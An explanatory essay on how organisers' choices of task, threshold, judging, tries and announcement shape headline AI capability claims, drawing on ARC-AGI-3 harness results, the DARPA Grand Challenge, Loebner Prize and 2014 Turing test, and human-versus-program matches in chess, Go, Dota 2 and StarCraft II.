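# How the Design of Public AI Prize Competitions Shapes Headline Capability Claims

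## What a public AI contest is, and what its organisers decide

A public AI contest is a competition, prize or challenge with stated rules that an artificial intelligence system can win, pass or fail. Several of the best-known claims about AI come from such contests, including the claims that a chatbot passed the Turing test and that a language model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the nonprofit, which owns the test, ran the same model with two different kinds of software around it.

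Both numbers are correct. People's decisions before and after the test determine which one reaches the public and whether it counts as a pass. The organiser is the person or body that sets the rules, chooses the judges and declares the result. The entrant is the person, team or company whose system takes the test. The threshold is the lowest score that counts as a pass or earns the prize, which is the money or title on offer. The headline claim is the short public statement of what the result shows.

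A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a scoring rule. *Towards impactful challenges* (2023) distinguishes it from a competition mainly by duration, since a competition runs for a limited period, usually in several phases, while a benchmark often has no end date. In practice, the distinction can be less clear. ARC Prize, for example, maintains a benchmark, ranks commercial models on it, and also holds a competition with prize money on the same family of tasks.

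Researchers disagree about how much a contest can prove. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, argue that competitions are the most rigorous tests available because their organisers have years of practice at preventing cheating. Nearly all of these researchers work at Kaggle, which hosts competitions. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) holds that the competition format is poorly suited to drawing general conclusions. These positions conflict less than they seem to. A contest with secret, new tasks can give a very trustworthy answer to a narrow question, and most problems with headline claims start when somebody treats that answer as if it settled a broader question.

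### The six choices

Every organiser decides six things: the task, the conditions, the threshold, the judging, the number of tries and entrants, and the announcement.

The choice of task does the most to determine what a pass can mean. A pass is easier to announce when a narrow task shares its name with a broad ability. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, tells evaluators to define the ability they want to measure before they test it, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. Familiar tasks are also easier to pass. Every major language model that Sculley and colleagues had tested knew the contents of Kaggle's standard test datasets in detail. Organisers guard against this with a held-out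 test set, which is a set of questions they keep from entrants so that nobody can fit a system to them.

Tests can be kept secret to different degrees. Sculley and colleagues would treat a test as leaked once anyone puts it online or sends it to a model over a network. By that rule, ARC Prize's "semi-private" tasks have already leaked, because the organisation sends them to model providers, which agree not to keep the data. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* states that some leakage is possible and reserves a separate, private set for the prize competition.

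Conditions cover time, tools, computing power and human help. For a language model, the most important condition is often the harness, the software that feeds the model its task, stores its notes and passes on its actions. Generous conditions make it easier to pass, which isn't necessarily unfair. The International Network's guidance distinguishes testing whether a given prompt suits a given model, which calls for constant settings, from finding out what a model can do at all, which calls for settings that bring out its best. A score from the second kind of test misleads when an announcement presents it alongside scores from the first. Runs can also exceed written limits. ARC Prize's policy caps a single run at $10,000, but its results page lists Astra's 62.7% run at $26,098.

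A threshold may be absolute, such as finishing a course within ten hours, or relative, such as coming first. A relative threshold almost guarantees a winner, however weak the field, whereas an absolute one can leave the prize unclaimed. Organisers can make passing easier by setting a low threshold or by choosing it after they see the scores. Pre-registration prevents the late choice by putting the claim, conditions, threshold and analysis on a public, dated record before the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes pre-registration in its framework for reporting AI evaluations, but its database leaves these commitments to separate registries because it collects only what evaluators are likely to publish with their results.

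The size of the test starts to matter when a score is close to the threshold, and some tests are small (an olympiad paper has six problems). *Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024), a handbook chapter for organisers, recommends, as a rule of thumb, using at least N = 100/E test examples for classification tasks, where E is the error rate organisers expect of the winner. The standard error of a small error rate is roughly √(E/N), so the rule keeps the uncertainty to about a tenth of E. For an expected error rate of about 10%, the organiser needs 1,000 examples, and the measured rate will then typically be off by about one percentage point.

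Judging can be nearly mechanical, as with an answer key, or rest on opinion, as at the 2014 event in London where organisers announced that a chatbot had passed the Turing test. A pass is easier to get from lenient judges than from expert or suspicious ones. Escalante and colleagues ask organisers who use human judges to publish the criteria, the procedure for breaking ties and, if possible, the judges' names. Organisers can also require verification, meaning that someone other than the entrant checks the result under known conditions. This makes a pass harder to announce, or at least slower.

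Each additional try or entrant makes it more likely that some system will pass by chance. Escalante and colleagues warn that entrants who see their test score after every submission will soon fit their systems to the leaderboard. Their remedy is a final phase in which each team gets one submission on fresh data. The danger may be smaller than it sounds. Sculley and colleagues were surprised by research showing that rankings on Kaggle's public leaderboards predicted rankings on hidden data remarkably well, even with thousands of teams. But a contest that limits submissions can still leave entrants free to choose which result to publicise. OpenAI notes on the model's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", where effort is how much the model reasons before it answers. The best score across several settings can only equal or beat the score at one of those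 settings fixed in advance.

The sixth choice is when and how to announce the result. Publishing on the day of a product launch gives a pass its largest audience before outsiders can examine it. Waiting for a check lets outsiders examine the result first, but the audience is smaller. ARC Prize's policy requires results to be published within 30 days of a model's public release, or of the end of testing if the model is already out, and bars sponsors from delaying them. Wording matters as much as timing, because it is easier to announce that a model passed than to add which software and setting it used and that it passed on one run.

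### The DARPA Grand Challenge

A 2004 desert race run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, is a simple example of these choices. DARPA offered $1 million for the driverless vehicle that completed the course fastest, provided it took less than ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started on 13 March. The one that went farthest, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered about 7 of the 142 miles, according to DARPA (2006) in a report to Congress. The prize went unclaimed, but Carnegie Mellon would have won if the rules had rewarded the greatest distance.

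DARPA tried again on 8 October 2005 with a $2 million prize and a 132-mile route. It cut 195 applicants to 23 finalists using videos, site visits and a qualifying event. The vehicles had to drive themselves throughout. DARPA closed the area to teams from late July and revealed the exact route two hours before each start, so the course served as a held-out test set. Five vehicles completed the route, and Stanford University's entry, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes.

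Even a contest decided by a finishing line needs a little judging. At sunset DARPA stopped the fifth vehicle, a truck named TerraMax, about 80 miles into the course, for the safety of the crew following it. Officials decided that it could still finish within the ten-hour limit and let it resume at sunrise. It finished at an average of 10.2 miles per hour, which works out at nearly 13 hours of driving. Five vehicles therefore completed the course, but only four did so within the limit. This did not affect the prize money, which only the fastest vehicle could win.

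DARPA changed the route and screened entrants more heavily the second time, so the two years can't be compared directly. An easier course might explain part of the improvement, but it is very unlikely to explain all of it, because 22 of the 23 finalists went farther than the best vehicle of 2004.

### From score to headline

Every test run begins with a full record of settings and actions, which is then reduced to a single score. The settings are lost first. Reuel and colleagues examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail that another team would need to repeat the test, such as how the evaluator prompted the model.

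Somebody then decides which score to report, and the other runs go unreported. Outsiders can seldom fill the gap. In the same survey, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Reported scores can also change quickly. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that Astra's listed rate of false statements on an internal test was 4.2% in the early afternoon, 2% by the evening and 4.2% again the next day. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run.

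Comparing the score with a threshold reduces it to a pass or a fail, so a system that clears the threshold by one question gets the same result as one that clears it by fifty. Reports of the result may also omit the threshold. DARPA's *Grand Challenge*, a short history on the agency's website, correctly records that five teams completed the 2005 course but omits the ten-hour limit, which one of them missed.

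The next step turns a pass into a statement about ability and leaves out the limits of the task. DARPA told Congress in a report that the race could be said to "demonstrate conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at militarily relevant distances and speeds. The claim is fair for that kind of route, but DARPA had surveyed and prepared the course, and a crew followed each vehicle with an emergency stop switch. DARPA added in the same report that safe driving in all environments remained a challenge. The result lacked what evaluators call external validity, which means that it holds outside the conditions of the test.

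The headline comes last and has little room for qualifications. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage had compared Astra with an older model without saying that the two scores came from different harnesses. A headline can still include such details. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, went on in the same headline to give the second, almost perfect score and mention the adapter that produced it.

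### Who gains from a pass, and who from a failure

Contests are expensive, and organisers want visible results for the money. *Practical issues* (Richard, Blum and colleagues, 2024) lists costs totalling about €390,000 for a four-month competition on running power grids, of which only €30,000 went on prizes, travel and the conference. DARPA spent $7.8 million on the 2005 race, not counting the prize. A pass brings the organiser attention. DARPA described media coverage as "an essential part of program impact" and reported many new proposals from people who had never worked with it. Some organisers want little besides attention, and Escalante and colleagues list public-relations and branding challenges as types of contest in their own right.

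A failure can serve an organiser nearly as well as a success, provided outsiders cannot blame it on a broken test or weak entrants. *Scientific American*, in a passage that DARPA quoted to Congress, called the 2004 race "a resounding success" because so many teams had attempted something so hard. DARPA (2014) recalls that it announced the second race one day after the first ended. Applications then rose from 106 to 195. Failures can also show what went wrong in a system's reasoning, which a perfect score cannot. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses two models' unsuccessful games to show that one settled on wrong theories of the rules, while the other stated the right idea but did not act on it.

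Entrants gain more from a pass than from a failure. High places on leaderboards help AI companies win customers and hire engineers, Forlini notes, and OpenAI had a possible stock-market listing in 2027 to consider. An entrant's own failure mostly helps it find out what went wrong. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) starts from a puzzlingly low score and attributes much of it to the harness, which is also a way of disputing that the failure was credible. Rivals' failures are more useful to an entrant because they make its own later pass look harder to achieve.

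Sponsors buy visibility and access to recruits. The backers of Stanford's 2005 team included a Volkswagen laboratory, Red Bull and the venture capital firm Mohr Davidow Ventures, whose employees ran the team's media relations. A company that sponsors a team gains little if the team loses, but a company that offers a prize gets publicity even if nobody wins, and then keeps the money. A success gives the press a date, a winner and a number to report. A failure has to be entertaining to compete for coverage, as in the 2004 race, when one vehicle hit a fence and some never moved.

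### What the evidence can establish

Contest records, such as rulebooks, score sheets and organisers' reports, show what an organiser chose and what happened next. Because each contest ran once, they cannot show what would have happened under other rules. Experiments that keep the system fixed and change one condition can, but only for the conditions tested, and the experimenter may have a stake in the result, as OpenAI did when it tested its own model under its own settings. Statistical analysis can show how likely a system is to pass by luck under a given rule, but not whether luck decided a particular contest. Documents about money and press coverage show who stood to benefit and which words spread, but a score can be correct even when someone had a motive to exaggerate. Much of the material on verification and pre-registration is recent advice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated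 Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice of draft guidance that the US standards agency published in January 2026, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

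## Contest records: programs that had to pass as human

Since 1991, organisers have held public contests in which people chat by text with hidden partners and try to tell programs from humans. Two of these contests led to announcements that a machine had passed the Turing test, the first in an entrant's advertisement and the second in a press release from the organisers. The surviving records are detailed enough to show which rules each claim depended on.

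### What Turing wrote

The British mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced it with a game. An interrogator asks a man and a woman in another room written questions and must decide which is which. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether it would fool the interrogator as often as the man did. He did not specify how often that was.

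The 30% threshold that organisers later used comes from a forecast elsewhere in the paper. Turing expected that in about fifty years, so around 2000, computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of "making the right identification" after five minutes of questions. The interrogator would therefore be wrong at least 30% of the time, which is the only basis for the "30% rule". Turing was predicting how far machines would have progressed by a certain date and did not write that a machine passes at 30%.

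### Boston, 8 November 1991

Hugh Loebner, a New York theatre equipment manufacturer, offered an annual prize for the most human-like program. The Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts ran the contest, and a committee under the philosopher Daniel Dennett spent almost two years planning it. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, who served as a referee, described the event in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

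Loebner required only that the contest be held every year and that a prize be awarded each time. The committee knew that no program of the time had a chance of passing as human in open conversation, so it changed the rules to give the programs one. Each program and each hidden human had a single topic, and the judges had to keep to it. Judges also had to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". The committee recruited ten judges through a newspaper job advertisement and chose people with no special expertise in computer science.

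Six programs entered. The committee had planned on four hidden humans, but some rented computers failed, so only two of the humans could take part. After a delay of almost two hours, the organisers cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven so that reporters could meet their deadlines.

Each judge ranked the eight participants from least to most human, and the program with the best average rank won $1,500. Judges also drew a line in their rankings between the participants they thought were machines and those they thought were human, but the line did not affect the prize.

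On average, the judges ranked both humans above all six programs. Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist ranked highest of the six and won the prize, which had to go to one of the programs. But five of the ten judges had classed PC Therapist as human, and that made a better story than the rankings. One newspaper ran the headline "Computer fools half of human panel", and Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test. Dennett threatened to sue on the committee's behalf, and Weintraub apparently withdrew the claim. By the 30% rule, however, PC Therapist would have passed easily, with 50%, in conversations a little longer than the ones Turing had mentioned.

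The restrictions helped Weintraub's program a great deal. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", which is a manner of talking, so a program that talked nonsense was still on topic. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later. Shieber pointed out that the rules forbade this, so Weintraub proposed asking the same question several times, which the rules also forbade.

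The computer failure probably added errors as well. The organisers had told judges to expect at least two humans, and there were now exactly two, so a judge who mistook one of them for a machine had to label a program as human. Robert Epstein, who organised the event, replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases. But two is a quarter of the eight cases in which judges took a program for a human.

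### Shieber's case against the prize, and Loebner's answer

Shieber argued that the design prevented any useful outcome. In his reconstruction, Turing reasoned that people show their intelligence by talking about anything, so a machine that nobody can tell from a person in such conversation must be intelligent too. If organisers restrict the conversation, a program can succeed without the abilities that open conversation requires, so its success no longer shows that it is intelligent.

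The topic restriction did not properly narrow the task. Shieber distinguishes a domain, such as finance, from a task, such as withdrawing money from an account, which a machine can do and a tester can score. Natural talk about one topic is still open-ended, and the referees could not agree where a topic stopped. One of them wanted to rule out a question about marmosets in the Washington zoo because it was not strictly about Washington. During the contest, a judge asked the human Shakespeare enthusiast why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson", which dismayed the referees watching over her shoulder.

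Shieber also thought the prize came too early. He compared it with the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, established in 1959 and won in 1977, which he thought worked because it had a clear purpose and the basic science already existed. He then imagined a yearly flight prize in Leonardo da Vinci's time for whoever got highest. Someone with springs on his shoes wins the first contest. Nobody can invent the aerofoil in a year, so every sensible entrant after that builds bigger springs. Twenty-five years later, the committee looks at all the springs and announces that flight has made little progress.

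Epstein concluded from the 1991 event that there had been "little progress" in the twenty-five years since ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's own words back on them. One newspaper reported the same event as a breakthrough. Shieber thought both conclusions were wrong. He didn't believe better rules would help, because the programs of the day could win only if the test rewarded tricks. He preferred awards in which people assess the research itself.

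Loebner answered in *Why a Loebner Prize*, published in the same journal in 1994. He said his main purpose was to develop the Turing test itself, which philosophers had discussed for decades but nobody had formally tried. He also wanted to advance AI and measure its progress, and he admitted to running a social experiment on whether one person's small effort could get a field moving. He guaranteed a prize so that entrants had to beat one another, not an imaginary perfect program, and he argued that weak early winners would encourage others to enter. On the springs, he replied that research on them might have been useful anyway, citing Mozart's soreness after a coach ride to Vienna in 1781, and that a yearly prize leaves time for long-term work because there is always another contest.

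Loebner had a point about the test itself, since people discover problems like the marmoset one only by running a contest. His answer on the springs is weaker, because another prize next year does not help a researcher whose half-built aerofoil will lose to springs again. The later winners support Shieber's argument. Richard Wallace's ALICE won in 2000, 2001 and 2004 (Stern 2005, *It's That Time of Year Again*). Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* describes ALICE as a very long list of prepared answers, with no memory of what a person had typed one exchange earlier.

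Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, regarded the contest as a publicity stunt that did nothing for the field. According to Salon (2003), he called the prize "obnoxious and stupid" and offered cash to anyone who could persuade Loebner to abolish it. An objection to the organiser's motives doesn't show that a result is wrong, but the wish for coverage did change the 1991 test, when the conversations were halved to meet press deadlines.

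From 1995 the restrictions no longer applied, and judges could talk about anything and ask trick questions. In a letter to Salon, Loebner (2003) noted that the "horrible rule" was gone and asked critics how his contest still differed from Turing's test. Dennett had wanted a different reform that would let only programs that could handle set exercises, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, reach the final. Loebner rejected it and Dennett resigned. In a message to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Loebner (2001) recalled that the whole committee resigned and that he then required a winning program to handle sound and pictures.

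By 2005 the contest offered $3,000 for the best program, however poor it was, and a $25,000 silver medal for one that met a higher standard. Stern believed that no program had ever won more than the lower prize. The final contest, in 2019, had no panel of judges.

### London, June 2014

Eugene Goostman, a program that plays a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, was one of the four finalists in 2005. It won Turing Test 2014, which the University of Reading held at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June.

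The organisers, Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, describe the design in *Can machines think?* (2015). In each test, a judge had five minutes to question both a program and a person in separate chat windows, knowing that one of them was a machine. Judges could ask anything as long as they were polite, and afterwards they marked each chat partner as human, machine or "unsure". Thirty judges each tested all five programs, making 150 tests and 300 conversations, half of them with people. Goostman's result is based on 30 of those tests.

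A program passed if judges failed to identify it as a machine in more than 30% of its tests, so it had to fool at least ten of thirty judges. Goostman fooled exactly ten, or 33%. The next best program, Elbot, reached 27%. A later section calculates how easily luck could produce such a score.

On 8 June the university announced the pass in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014). The release presents Turing's forecast as the rule of the test, under which a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time. It says Goostman "managed to convince 33% of the human judges" that it was human. The verdicts Warwick and Shah published the following year contradict this. Of the ten judges counted as convinced, six marked Goostman as human and four marked it "unsure".

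An unsure judge has arguably not made "the right identification", so it is defensible to count those four towards Turing's figure. It is not accurate to say that Goostman had convinced them. The same thirty score sheets give very different results under different rules:

| What counts in Goostman's favour | Judges out of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The judge marked Goostman as human | 6 | 20% |
| The judge marked Goostman as human or "unsure" (the organisers' rule) | 10 | 33% |
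| The judge was wrong or unsure about either Goostman or the person | 13 | 43% |
| The judge marked the person as the machine, and Goostman as human or "unsure" | 3 | 10% |

The 10% in the last row follows from the published verdicts and comes closest to the game of 1950, in which the interrogator has to say which is which. Four of the six judges who called Goostman human also called the person human, although they knew that one of the two was a machine. Turing's rules would not have allowed that answer. In all, seven judges gave Goostman and the person the same mark. If the other judges had kept to the preferences their marks suggest, all seven would have had to guess wrong for Goostman to fool ten judges.

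The news site phys.org carried the release on 9 June as *First Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history*. Its text is nearly identical to the one in the university's archive, but on phys.org the test "was passed for the very first time by supercomputer Eugene Goostman", and the five entrants are "five supercomputers". The archived release has "computer programme" in both places, with a note at the foot explaining the correction. The phys.org version also reports that Goostman convinced 33% of the judges but omits that there were thirty of them, and it lacks the closing list of details about the format. It is unclear whether phys.org cut these details or the university added them later. A version of the phys.org page from April 2024 still has the uncorrected wording.

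### The organisers' defence and Shieber's reply

Warwick and Shah make a much better case in their papers than the university made in its release. Anyone running the Turing test has to choose a length and a threshold, and Turing's paper contains a figure for each. Their 2016 paper, *The Importance of a Human Viewpoint on Computer Natural Language Capabilities*, also quotes a 1952 BBC radio discussion in which Turing said that the machine must take in "a considerable portion of a jury", and that the jurors should not be experts about machines. A third of a jury is arguably a considerable portion. On this reading, the inexperienced judges whom critics see as a flaw were part of Turing's design.

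The organisers can also point to ways they made a pass harder. Conversation was unrestricted, unlike in Boston. Judges compared the program directly with a person, which Warwick and Shah had found in earlier work to be harder for programs than a one-to-one chat. John Barnden, a professor at the University of Birmingham, adjudicated independently. The organisers chose the 33% count when a looser reading would have given them 43%. The judges were also not an especially gullible group. They included a Fellow of the Royal Society and three professors, and one of those who marked Goostman as human was a robotics expert.

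Many critics attribute the result to the persona. Warwick and Shah reply that a program needs some character to imitate human conversation, and that in most of the ten transcripts Goostman does not reveal who it is supposed to be. One judge took it for an adult native speaker of English. This is a fair reply to the claim that the persona explains everything, but the organisers had told judges that the hidden humans might include children and people whose first language was not English, which made odd replies easier to forgive. Vladimir Veselov, who created the program, said in the university's release that the boy's age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". Weintraub had earlier used whimsy to excuse his program's odd replies.

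Some people tried Goostman online and found it poor. Warwick and Shah reply that the program had to fool the judges on the day, and that the online version might have little in common with the one tested. They concede that twelve expert judges would probably not have been fooled. They also say the Turing test has never been a test of intelligence, and in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015) they examine claims that a pass would mean human-like intelligence. Their view of the test makes the result easier to defend, but also a smaller achievement than the "historic milestone in artificial intelligence" the university had announced.

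Within days of the event, Shieber argued in *…that's not Turing's Test…* (2014) that a machine passes Turing's test when judges do no better than chance at unmasking it. The London judges had identified Goostman almost 70% of the time. Turing's famous sentence predicts success at a much easier task. Shieber suggested that ELIZA had arguably managed that decades earlier, but this may overstate ELIZA's performance. In the controlled tests reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), interrogators took ELIZA for the human 23% of the time.

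His point about time was stronger. Luke Hunsberger, a computer scientist who had been one of the judges, told him that the five minutes covered both conversations and that the system often responded slowly. Hunsberger estimated that a judge might manage four or five exchanges with each partner. Losing time to delays departs from Turing's original game, but splitting the time does not, because Turing's interrogator also had to question two people.

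Shieber also reproduced a chat between the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Goostman. Asked how many legs a camel has, the program answered "Something between 2 and 4" and changed the subject. Warwick and Shah's point about online versions may apply to this chat, but their own transcripts show the same habits. When a judge typed "I live in a prison of abstractions", Goostman replied, "Tell me more about Prison. I like to learn about different places!" The judge took Goostman for a human teenager and the person in the other window for a machine.

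Shieber's reading of the 1950 paper is better, because a forecast of partial success is not a definition of success. The organisers' reading is still a natural one, and Shieber's own 1994 report described the 70% sentence as a prediction that computers would pass the test "at a reasonably sophisticated level". Warwick and Shah could reasonably have announced that, by one way of counting, Turing's forecast had come true about fourteen years late, which would have been accurate but much less newsworthy.

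### A bet with the rules fixed in advance

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 at stake. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet. Turing had left the length of the test and the skill of the judges open, so *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) set out rules for both sides in advance.

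Three judges each interview one computer and three humans for two hours apiece, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews. To pass, the computer must be called human by at least two judges. The judges also rank all four candidates, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the humans. The ranking addresses the problem seen in the London score sheets, because a generous judge who marks every candidate as human must still rank one last.

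These rules are far more demanding than the ones in London, but they leave some details open. A session consists of at least three trials, and the published rules do not state how many the computer must win. Either man can pay for extra sessions before 2029, so the computer may get several tries, although the foundation need not hold more than two sessions. A three-person committee will pick the judges and write the detailed procedures. Each side has one member, and those two choose the third together. However, neither side can quietly lower the threshold after seeing a score, and both have a reason to watch the other.

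Kurzweil wins the bet if a machine passes, but he did not welcome the London result. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he posted a transcript of his own, found Goostman lacking, and expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed. The bet remained unsettled in early December 2026. On a question that Barnett (2020) posted to the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters give a computer an 85% chance of passing under these rules before 2030.

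### How far the records go

Warwick and Shah published the individual verdicts, so anyone can recount them and see that the choice of rule decided whether Goostman passed. The conditions on the day are harder to reconstruct because their accounts differ. In their 2015 paper, Warwick and Shah write that judges could see both complete transcripts before deciding. In the 2016 paper, they write that the screen cut off when time ran out and judges had to rely on first impressions. A judge who can reread an evasive answer has a much better chance of noticing it.

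Comparisons between years are even weaker. Warwick and Shah report a steady improvement in the best program's score from their 2008 tests through 2012 to 2014. But they also changed the communication system and recruited new judges and new hidden humans, and any of these changes could have moved the score by a few judges. Loebner hoped his annual contest would measure the state of the art, but according to Salon, a different institution ran it each year from the first committee's departure until 2002, with a new committee that started from scratch.

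## Contest records: matches between people and game-playing programs

At the 2014 Turing test in London, whether a chatbot passed depended on how the organisers counted "unsure" verdicts. Games seem to avoid this problem because their rules determine who wins. Google gave that reason in August 2025 for launching Game Arena, a platform on which AI models play one another. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says that games provide "a clear, unambiguous signal of success".

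A match is a series of games arranged by an organiser, who decides how many games there are, who the opponent is, how long each side may think and what each side may study beforehand. The organiser also chooses how the program receives the position and enters its moves, which version of the game the two sides play, and whether the loser gets a rematch. The order of play can matter too. In Four in a Row on the standard board, the first player can always force a win. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites 2,424 games of Dark Hex, in which players can't see each other's stones, and the first player won 61.6% of them. Organisers can cancel that advantage by making players swap sides, but most of their other choices have no neutral option.

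### Chess: the Fredkin Prize and Deep Blue

In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin set up a prize at Carnegie Mellon University for progress in computer chess. It had three awards, which the Chess Programming Wiki lists as $5,000 for the first machine to reach master standard, $10,000 for international master and $100,000 for beating the world champion. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories won the first award with their machine Belle. Five graduate students at Carnegie Mellon won the second with Deep Thought.

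Accounts of that second threshold differ. Time magazine described it as a grandmaster rating, one title above international master. Either way, Deep Thought qualified through its results in ordinary tournaments, against people who had not entered to play a computer. Berliner (1989), in *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize*, reports that it tied for second in a field of more than 20 masters but only for eighteenth at the US Open, where it had hardware and software bugs. A rating averages results from good and bad weeks, but the largest award required a win over one person, which made a short match much more important.

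IBM hired members of the Deep Thought team and built Deep Blue, which could examine about 200 million positions a second. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat an early version 4–2 in Philadelphia in February 1996. IBM improved the machine and staged a second match in New York in May 1997, with $700,000 for the winner and $400,000 for the loser. The company was therefore organiser, sponsor and entrant. Fredkin's prize had specified the opponent 17 years earlier, but IBM negotiated the match conditions with Kasparov.

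Deep Blue won the six-game match 3.5–2.5. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, the next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the last in 19 moves. Analysts soon found that Kasparov had resigned the second game in a position he could probably have drawn. If he had drawn it and the other results had stayed the same, the score would have been 3–3, and nobody could have announced that a computer had beaten the champion in a match.

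Preparation for the 1997 match favoured Deep Blue. IBM's team, which included grandmasters, could study games from Kasparov's whole career, while he had none by the 1997 version of the program. The rules also let the team adjust the program between games. After the second game, Kasparov suspected that a person had helped Deep Blue and asked for its logs, the records of its calculations. IBM did not give him the logs during the match but later published them on its website. He asked for a rematch, but IBM declined and retired the machine.

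Nobody has produced evidence that a person chose any of Deep Blue's moves. In his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, Kasparov thought more highly of the IBM team than he had at the time, and less highly of both sides' play. Deep Blue did beat the reigning world champion in a match at normal tournament speed, as claimed, and its team collected the $100,000. But a one-point margin over six games is weak evidence that it was the stronger player. More games could have settled that question, but IBM had little reason to risk a result it had already announced.

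### Go: AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

In January 2016, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 and would next play Lee Sedol of South Korea, who had won 18 international titles. The terms were public before the match began in Seoul on 9 March. The two sides would play all five games, under Chinese rules, even if one of them won the first three. Each player would have two hours of thinking time and then three one-minute periods, and the winner would receive $1 million.

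AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth after Lee played an unexpected move in the middle of the board, and won the fifth, for a final score of 4–1. The rules required all five games to be played. If the match had stopped once one side had won it, the score would have been 3–0, and the public would not have seen AlphaGo misjudge a position and lose.

DeepMind also benefited from some of the conditions. Lee had expected to win easily, partly because he judged AlphaGo by its games against Fan Hui five months earlier. The program had become much stronger since then, and he had no recent games to study. DeepMind could accurately say that AlphaGo had beaten one of the best players of the past decade, but not the best player in the world, because several players, including Ke Jie of China, had higher ratings than Lee. The terms had been public long enough that nobody could accuse DeepMind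 of choosing them afterwards.

### Video games: OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

Chess and Go programs play the same game as people. Fair matches are harder to set up in video games, which have far more rules and depend partly on how quickly players see and act. Organisers must decide how much of the game to include and what a program may see and do.

Dota 2 is a fantasy battle game between two teams of five, in which each player picks one of more than a hundred characters, called heroes. OpenAI's team of programs, OpenAI Five, lost two games to professional teams at the game's world championship in August 2018. On 13 April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in San Francisco. OpenAI said this was the first time an AI system had beaten the world champions at an esport.

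In OpenAI's Dota 2 match against the world champions, the two sides chose from only 17 heroes, and the rules excluded items and abilities that create extra units for a player to control. OpenAI said it had trained versions of its system with up to 25 heroes, but with the new heroes they reached only about the level of the top 5% of players and were not improving fast enough to be ready for the match. OpenAI both organised the match and competed in it, and it limited the game to what its system could master in time. It was open about this, but the claim that its system "beat the world champions at Dota 2" omitted the restriction.

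Later that month, OpenAI let the public play against the system for four days under the same restricted rules, which IBM had not done with its own system. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Its 42 losses came against 29 teams, so at least one team beat it more than once. These games are better evidence than the two against OG that the system was very strong at the restricted game, although few of the opponents were professionals. They don't show how well it would have played with a hundred heroes.

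DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which players build and command armies. In December 2018, it beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each in private matches. DeepMind broadcast the games on 24 January 2019. All ten took place on one map, and both sides played the Protoss, one of the game's three races, though Wünsch normally played a different one. The players faced a different version of AlphaStar in each game, so a weakness they noticed in one game might be absent in the next.

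Players objected most strongly to what AlphaStar could see and how fast it could act. A person has to move the camera to look at different parts of the map, whereas AlphaStar received information about everything visible to its side at once. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar performed fewer actions per minute on average than the professionals. Critics replied that the average was the wrong measure, because AlphaStar made bursts of very fast, precise actions in battle, while many of a person's clicks are redundant. This was a good objection, because a low average can include a few seconds of superhuman control, which can be enough to decide a battle.

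During the January broadcast, Komincz played one more game, against a new version that had to move a camera, and won. The camera was only one possible reason for his win. DeepMind had trained the new version for only a week, and Komincz distracted its army with repeated small raids, which might have worked against the earlier versions as well.

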